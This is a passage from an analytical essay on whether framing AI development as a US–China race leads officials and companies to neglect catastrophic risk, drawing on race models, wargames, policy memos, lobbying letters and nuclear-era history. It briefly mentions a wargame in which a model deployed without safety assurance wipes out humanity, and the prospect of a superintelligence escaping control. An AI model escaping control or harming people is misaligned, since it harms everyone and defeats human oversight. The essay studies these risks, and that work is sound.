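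The finding about prizes bears more directly on talk of an AI race. Participants in these experiments know how the prize is divided only because the researchers tell them. If people gamble because they believe the winner takes everything, an official who hears that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world could gamble too, whether or not the claim is true. However, an official may discount the claim if it comes from a lobbyist, whereas the participants had reason to trust the researchers.

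### Races on paper

Formal models of AI races leave out psychology and calculate what well-informed competitors would do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

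Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a little more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.)

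The chances of disaster below come from the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everyone knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A race frame might affect the enmity, *e*. Someone who says that a Chinese victory would be intolerable is in effect arguing that *e* is close to 1. In the two-team case with no information, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half. The teams in the model know exactly how likely a disaster is and run the risk because they dread losing.

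Race talk also often includes news about how close the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that disaster is more likely when teams know everyone's ability than when they know nobody's. With that knowledge, the stronger team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. So if race talk made Americans more hostile to a Chinese success, a given lead would allow less of the caution that Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope to gain from it.

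Nobody has measured how much a speech changes *e*, though, and real governments don't choose safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, unsafe developers work faster but risk a personal setback, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. When supremacy is far off, careful developers usually take over because earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. When it is close, speed matters most. Fear that AGI is imminent would therefore push people towards Unsafe play even if they cared only about their own earnings.

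When the prize is close and Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones, the model has two thresholds for setback risk. Two Unsafe developers do better than two Safe ones if the risk is below 33 percent, because 1.5 times their chance of avoiding a setback is then more than 1. Whether Safe behaviour spreads depends on how a developer does against a mixture of opponents. Across one race against a Safe opponent and one against an Unsafe opponent, a Safe developer wins half a prize in total. An Unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, 1.5 times as fast, unless a setback takes them away. The Safe developer therefore does better only if the setback risk is above 78 percent.

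Han and colleagues call the range between 33 and 78 percent a dilemma zone, because everyone ends up choosing Unsafe even though they would all be better off choosing Safe. They want regulation in this range, but warn that below 33 percent it would do harm by holding back worthwhile risk-taking.

The 60 percent cap lies inside the dilemma zone and the 90 percent cap lies above it, so the model predicts that players would be much more careful with the higher cap, but they weren't. The comparison is rough, because the final prize in the experiment was smaller relative to the points from each round than the thresholds assume. Fernández Domingos and Han then added a strategy to the model in which a player starts Unsafe and afterwards copies the opponent. The new version reproduces the overall pattern, but they added the strategy after seeing the data, and the model fits best when its players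 choose with a lot of random noise. Its fit to this experiment therefore gives limited reason to trust its predictions for another.

### Playing America and China

In role-playing exercises, people play governments and companies and talk through a crisis. These exercises are much less controlled than the pairs game, but the players are often the kind of people who advise or become decision makers.

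The best-known game is Intelligence Rising, first described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes recurring patterns in 43 games held over four years, based on the experiences of the people who ran them.

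For TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, a journalist watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a game in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which made an invasion of Taiwan more likely in the game. None of the teams spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time under these conditions, but they kept putting capabilities first. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

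These players heard about the danger and still gave it low priority, which is what critics of race talk fear. But people may race in a game because racing is fun. The organizers think that very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous, and they wrote those assumptions into the rules. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated, told TIME that he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. A session might therefore increase the risk players perceive, even if they neglect safety while playing. Researchers could test this by asking players to estimate the risk before and after a session.

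The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, runs exercises that are closer to a real meeting. Players advise the president on a crisis, with somebody acting as the national security adviser. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. The scenario strongly frames AI as a race, yet players disagreed about what to do. Those who thought falling behind China mattered more than threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage for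 an understanding with China.

Players given the same race scenario still disagreed about the danger. Their recommendations varied with their opinions about the danger, which many of them probably held before the game. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues had no group that faced the American company's request without the Chinese programme, so they can't tell how much the rivalry influenced the players.

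Serving officials have played similar games in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to plan for AGI, and played out a race between the two countries to see how it might unfold. Sullivan won't say how the games ended. He became more worried about AI going catastrophically wrong while he was in office, but the games may have had little to do with it, because he had many other sources of information.

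## What speeches, strategies and lobbying show

Outsiders can't study secret games like the White House's, but officials and companies publish strategies, speeches and lobbying letters. In a few of these, a decision maker weighs the danger of AI against the danger of losing a race, a choice an experiment would have to simulate. The writers have real money and authority, unlike volunteers playing for a couple of pounds. But nobody assigned them a frame at random, so if an official writes about a race and plays down a risk, the race may have changed his mind, or he may already have thought the risk was small.

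### Counting the language

CSET researchers studied some 4,000 articles and sorted each description of AI as a competition by whether its purpose was to explain the world, argue for change or criticize the frame itself. Argument and criticism were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters, a news agency, so the results depend partly on which publications researchers include. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments were the institutions most often connected with using the frame to argue for change. The researchers warn that the perception of an arms race could lead great powers to disregard safety, but they counted references to competition, not safety, so their data can't test the warning.

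Schiff counted both kinds of language in tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, tweets by the public with the hashtag #AI, and New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He searched for keywords from three frames: ethics (which covered bias, transparency, human rights and safety), innovation, and geopolitical competition. A text counted towards a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count towards several. The percentages below are calculated from his totals.

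| Source | Texts about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are probably high because a long article is likely to contain at least one keyword from each list. Counts like this record whether a subject came up but don't measure how much weight the writer gave it.

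Between early 2017 and the end of 2019, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that mentioned competition rose from almost none to about a quarter, while the share that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half. Talk of competition therefore doesn't appear to have crowded out talk of ethics. This is only weak evidence about whether it crowds out concern about catastrophe, because members of Congress tweeted so little about AI that they had plenty of room to discuss both subjects, and ethics is a much broader subject than catastrophe.

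Schiff tested whether the public's tweets influence those of Congress. In weeks when the public's tweets about AI were one standard deviation above average, members of Congress sent about 22 percent more tweets about AI than average. The increase was 20 percent for tweets about innovation but only 4 percent for tweets about competition, which could easily be chance (p = 0.73). Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen only to experts on geopolitical and military questions. If so, race talk reaches Congress from specialists and perhaps lobbyists rather than voters. But Congress sent only 187 tweets about competition, too few to detect a modest influence. Schiff also warns that outside events could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet.

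In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined how writers describe danger. They chose 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientific organizations and articles from CNN and the New York Times, and labelled passages with 30 codes. They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Writers who use the language of threat name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures, while those who use the language of risk describe harms that could have many causes and call for precautions, such as safety margins.

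| Subject of the passage | Times it also mentioned catastrophe | Times it also mentioned an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Security | 29 | 25 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |

This fits the worry that people who are thinking about enemies forget about catastrophe, but different people wrote these passages. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the language of a government text seemed to depend on which department or agency produced it, and that scientific organizations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity. A defence official who writes about enemies and a scientist who writes about extinction may each just be writing about what their job covers. The sample is also small, and the codes cover security language in general, not just talk of a race.

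### Setting one danger against another

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sent its senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy. In it, Hegseth writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Two sentences later, he tells them they "must accept" that the risks of slowness outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, he is openly accepting a risk because of a race.

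Hegseth may mean something else, though. He doesn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another. In the sentence after the remark, he orders officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. He could be telling offices to act before everyone agrees, in which case the remark is about bureaucracy and shows nothing about how he ranks loss of control.

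His general attitude to risk is clearer. He tells the department to approach trade-offs involving risk "as if we were at war". He orders a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. He wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. These are the exceptional measures that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells associate with the language of threat. The memo doesn't use the word "safety", although it also has a classified annex. It refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but doesn't mention China.

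Most of the strategy is about using existing AI in the military, so the accidents it makes more likely are mainly in war. These could be terrible if AI helps to plan attacks, as Hegseth intends. He doesn't discuss whether to build a superintelligence that might escape control, so the memo is weak evidence of how much of that risk he would accept.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, opens with the "race to achieve global dominance". They compare it to the space race and say that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Of their three principles, the first two are about American workers and keeping AI free of ideological bias. Under the third, which is about danger, the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing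 American technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

The order of a list proves little, but the three officials use the word "dangerous" only once in the introduction, to describe the Biden administration's actions to regulate AI, which Trump had rescinded. The body of the plan does include measures on AI's risks, such as research on controlling AI systems.

The plan's introduction says that the United States must "achieve" dominance, but a few lines later it says that the country must "retain" it. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Rubio similarly said that America "must continue to be the dominant force". Under prospect theory, presenting dominance as something the country already has and could lose, rather than as a prize to win, should encourage gambling. Rubio also called winning "non-negotiable". Taken literally, this would mean that no chance of catastrophe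 is too high a price for victory, but politicians often use the term loosely.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, went further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. He dismissed four of five other dangers, including the danger that AI will kill us, as "not actually real". He accepted the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thought that existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. In an annotated copy of the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs, who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, objects that Andreessen answers people who do by calling them a cult.

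Andreessen counts a Chinese victory as a risk of AI, so he might tell a pollster that AI is very risky even though he thinks the chance of extinction is negligible. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Transformer reports. A researcher who counted words like "risk" and "safety" in such texts would overestimate how much the writers worry about losing control of AI.

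### Race talk as an argument against rules

According to Abiri, race talk leads to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He says this view assumes that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation slows it down, and that racing without safeguards leaves it more secure overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that rivals catch up within months, that companies report working faster under well-designed rules, and that deregulation would put dangerous capabilities in the hands of adversaries.

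His evidence that officials hold this view consists of quotations he selected, so it can't show how common the view is. Some of the quotations are also milder than the view he describes. Vice President JD Vance, for example, warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, which doesn't rule out all regulation.

Companies also used the argument in the fight over California's SB 1047. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the Andreessen Horowitz website with the warning about China also provided a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have stopped companies from releasing them if an unreasonable risk of hazardous use remained. Every major American AI company was lobbying against it or belonged to a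 group that was, though members don't always share a trade group's position.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. The firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told him that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. But none of the letter's seven main objections, listed near the start, is about China. They cover subjects such as start-ups, criminal penalties, vague wording and open-source models. China comes up again later as one of the places developers might move to.

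The firm also argued that the bill would bring little benefit, because existing laws already prohibit weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. This could be solution aversion, but lobbyists would probably make this argument whatever they believed, so the letter is poor evidence about how much danger they saw.

OpenAI supported the aim of developing powerful AI safely but opposed the bill, arguing that AI's importance for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" called for federal rules instead of state ones. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. Fortune (2024) mentions the possibility of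 China taking the lead among several objections from the bill's opponents, who included AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the companies' letters can't show which of their arguments, if any, influenced him.

In a letter about California's AI safety rules, OpenAI (2025) asked the reader to imagine the space race if regulations had held back the state's aerospace industry. The company argued that Chinese firms would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent standards. It asked California to follow the standards of the United States and the European Union, using the race to argue for one set of rules over several.

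Companies had been using the race argument for years by then. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 he was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. He has used much the same argument about very different technologies, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on a fresh assessment of each one's dangers.

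OpenAI also sent the White House suggestions for the AI Action Plan. They mention China more than 30 times and cite competition with it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training data. But Trump had already made AI dominance official policy in January 2025, so OpenAI may have been repeating language it knew officials liked.

Companies that agree there is a race can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. At least in Nvidia's case, the company's version of the race supports a policy it would probably want anyway, since it would sell more chips.

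### The case that the race is real

A company can have a financial interest in an argument and still be right. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the AI race or the importance of winning it, though one of the observers it quoted works for an investment firm, Wedbush Securities.

Advocates can also argue that losing the race could be catastrophic. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world. If that country were a dictatorship, billions of people might permanently lose their freedom. A winner that took few precautions could also cause the accident that a more careful rival had avoided. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that country unable to deter a nuclear attack,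 though the political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could prevent this. If these fears are justified, an official who has never considered a Chinese victory is overlooking a serious danger, and race talk that makes her accept more risk of an accident may improve her judgement.

In the essay *Racing toward clarity*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. On this view, the danger lies in the period when nobody knows who will get AGI first or what it will be able to do. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries might go to war because each thought it would win. Getting through this period quickly would leave fewer years in which that could happen.

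Whether this works depends on how much more dangerous racing makes each year. In the invented example below, going faster halves the period of uncertainty but doubles the chance of losing control of AI.

| Path | Years of uncertainty | Chance of war in each year | Chance of losing control of AI | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 10 | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| Faster | 5 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
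| Faster, with more tension | 5 | 4% | 10% | 27% |

Racing is safer in the second row because it avoids five years of possible war. In the third row, racing also makes war more likely in each year, enough to outweigh that benefit. Rendall and colleagues expect something like the third row. They argue that a race would encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and would make each country fear that the balance of power was shifting. The argument for racing also assumes that the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives, but a new period of uncertainty could begin if AGI soon leads to something much more powerful.

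### What China appears to be doing

The advocates' case is weaker if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Some of the evidence for this comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He told Transformer that the Communist Party has long thought about AI in terms of what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals five years from now.

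China's actions seem to fit this description. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that enlarging today's language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a physical body.

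This evidence has limits. China could have a secret programme, although one large enough to matter would be hard to hide. Its leaders could also change their minds, and Chinese companies have shown that they can catch up quickly. An AGI race also wouldn't have to involve the state. The American companies are racing without any central pool of government computing power, so the Chinese government's restraint doesn't show that Chinese companies aren't racing too. Their shortage of money and advanced chips is better evidence that they would struggle to win.

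The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because they often mean different races. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, says that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. That is close to the competition that Sacks wants America to win. There is good evidence of a race for markets and military uses, but not of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Yet only a race to something as powerful as superintelligence could justify a large risk of losing control of AI. An official who accepts a risk of catastrophe because of evidence of the race for markets has confused the two.

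American race talk may also affect how Chinese decision makers treat the danger. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but a study of American officials alone would miss any such effect.

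### Which came first

An official who already thinks catastrophe is far-fetched has good reason to adopt a race frame, because it makes regulation look foolish. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Anyone who believes this will see little danger of losing control of AI soon, and will probably think of the race as a competition for customers.

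In at least one case, an official cited the AI race to defend a decision that had already been made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later argued that R1 had shown how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. News of R1's success can't have been the reason for the revocation, though Trump may already have been worried about China.

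Biden's officials also feared losing a race with China, yet Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that his 2023 executive order on AI mainly used the language of risk, and that "risk" and "regulation" were the most common codes in their analysis. Two administrations used the same frame but weighed the danger differently. So talking about a race doesn't by itself make a government neglect the risks of AI, although Biden's officials might have done more about them if they hadn't worried about China.

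Beliefs about how powerful AI will become could also produce both the race talk and the worry. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence soon, so he fears both a Chinese victory and a failure of alignment. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology will fear neither. A researcher who compared these two people might conclude that race talk makes people worry more about catastrophe, when the talk and the worry both come from their forecasts of how powerful AI will become.

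Officials and companies also write to persuade, so their texts may not reveal what they privately believe. An official who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe might leave it out of a document about winning because mentioning it would weaken the message. Even small changes of wording can depend on the audience. The White House plan promises the winner "economic and military benefits", while the summary on the *AI Action Plan* website promises "economic and security benefits".

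To get closer to causes, researchers could record what each member of Congress said about AI's dangers before and after first describing AI as a race, and see whether the warnings became rarer. Schiff's 187 tweets would have been too few for this, but Congress now talks about AI much more. Even then, an event such as DeepSeek's release could both lead a legislator to start talking about a race and change her mind about the danger. Private records would help more, because minutes and drafts can show what officials feared before they settled on a public message. Most of these records are still secret for AI, but historians of earlier arms races can read many of them.

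## What earlier arms races show

During the nuclear arms race, a decision maker named the chance of extinction he would accept to beat a rival. This may be the only such case.

### Racing Germany

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists in America were Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) quotes Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, on why he didn't drop the idea: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious".

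In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists at Berkeley, suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned. The group's leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they discussed the danger at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan.

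Compton described his reasoning to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck wrote, in her own words, that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. This threshold inspired the 2026 survey of national security practitioners.

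Compton's limit of three in a million on the risk of extinction was very low for someone who feared a Nazi bomb. Suppose he thought that building the American bomb would cut the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. His limit would then make sense only if he considered the end of humanity more than 30,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. If Buck reported him correctly, a decision maker can believe he is in a race, dread losing it and still tolerate almost no risk of extinction.

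### Compton's odds and Bethe's certainty

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, denied that there had ever been any odds to accept. When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, he replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. (Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.)

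In a 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe said that he had looked at the problem in 1942, found ignition of the atmosphere "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. He thought the idea kept worrying Compton because Compton never saw the calculations. Compton described a leader setting a limit and checking the danger against it, while Bethe described physicists answering a question of physics, with no limit affecting the decision. Both men were recalling events from many years before.

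Bethe was right about the physics, but his colleagues had less reason for certainty in 1945 than he had later. Wiescher and Langanke point out that before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not call ignition impossible. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with later bombs, because the first conclusions relied on longer extrapolations. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for an instant at Trinity that the atmosphere had caught fire.

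In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote a secret report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They lacked measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate near the maximum that the size of the nuclei allowed. They found that the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it, but called for more work. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a magazine article, Bethe (1946) called the bombs safe "by enormous margins".

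In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a computer calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory that assumed a 375-megaton explosion and deliberately exaggerated reaction rates. The simulated nuclear reactions in the air died out after producing less than 2.5 percent of the explosion's energy.

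Ord argues that the wartime scientists reached the right answer under poor conditions. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work, and people who wanted the bomb had a motive to find it safe. He compares their calculation with one for a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

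Errors like this matter when the limit is three in a million. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ignition calculation contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance that the air would burn if it did. The risk from such a mistake alone would be ten in a million, over three times Compton's limit, however reassuring the calculation looked.

Manhattan Project scientists noticed the danger that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they worked on it even though they believed they were in a race. But according to Nautilus, fear of a German bomb persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to press ahead while others did the calculations. The secrecy that came with the race also weakened those calculations as a check.

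### After the rival dropped out

In late 1944, American investigators in newly captured Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learnt that the Germans had given up, he left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. The Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

By then the project had momentum. Ord reports that the United States spent $1.8 billion on it in the last three years of the war, compared with $15 million in the three years before. The country was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of his own programme after the Potsdam Conference in the summer of 1945, so a real race soon began.

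Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". Ord defends the decision to race because the Germans had begun with more political support, they had the industry to build a bomb, and nobody in America could be sure they wouldn't. He concedes that signs of the American effort slightly sped up the German one. His defence is much stronger for 1942 than for 1945. Fear of Germany explains why scientists asked for the project, but it doesn't explain why the government carried on and finished it in 1945, when the Americans had better information.

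### A gap that did not exist

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also have carried a warhead to America. A month later, a secret committee advising President Eisenhower warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the 1960 election.

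Some of the people closest to the nuclear arms race were terrified. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that he and a colleague didn't join its generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. He had read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In September 1961, when the United States had about forty, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Ellsberg recalled that four were actually found.

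Belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union helped to justify a large American build-up, but it can't be the whole explanation. Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes, doubted the gap and resisted much of the spending that the Gaither committee proposed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap. Kennedy still asked Congress in March 1961 to double the country's capacity to produce Minuteman missiles and to speed up the building of missile submarines. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The air force had wanted more, and Kennedy had promised voters strength, so the build-up could continue without belief in the gap.

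The effect on safety was mixed. The US Air Force kept some of its bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that Soviet missiles could not catch them on the ground. In January 1961 one of these planes broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs. An engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. But fear of surprise attack also led the United States to put missiles in submarines and underground silos, where they could survive an attack, so that a president would have less reason to fire at the first warning. A 1958 RAND study of the risk of accidental and unauthorised explosions recommended locks on the weapons, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

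Ellsberg's colleagues saw a high risk of a catastrophic Soviet attack. This led them to support an arms build-up, because they saw more American missiles as the way to prevent an attack. An official working on AI who is very worried about a Chinese superintelligence could reason in the same way.

### Cuba

The build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and an American official said so publicly in October 1961. The following year Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect the island from an American invasion, but the missiles would also have narrowed the gap cheaply. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more. If he mainly wanted to narrow the gap, he was taking the kind of risk that prospect theory predicts from someone who feels he is losing. In that case, the false belief that the United States was behind had helped to create a real gap in its favor,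 which made the Soviet Union more reckless.

Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at "between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought the chance of nuclear war was nearer one in a hundred. Even Bundy's figure is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit, and Kennedy took the risk anyway. But Kennedy had no risk-free option, while Compton could have stopped the project. Kennedy thought accepting the missiles might lead to a worse confrontation later.

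Kennedy's actions during the Cuban missile crisis show that he was trying to lower the danger without appearing to give way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, urged him to bomb the missile sites. He chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to retreat, and promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. His administration hid that promise from the public for years. A researcher who had only his speeches would have underestimated how much he would concede to avoid a war.

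Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments had set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they kept building missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force until it roughly matched the American one around 1970, and the first agreement limiting such weapons followed in 1972. The crisis seems to have made both leaders less willing to risk a confrontation, but it had much less effect on their military spending.

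Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses this history to argue for an AI agreement between the United States and China. He says that Moscow would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China should want to talk now, because being behind leaves it exposed to an American attack. The test ban offers some support for negotiating from behind, since Khrushchev signed it when the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles, but it restricted only where countries could test.

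### The early 1980s

US-Soviet rivalry peaked again in 1983. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and weeks later a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack, although historians dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the threat.

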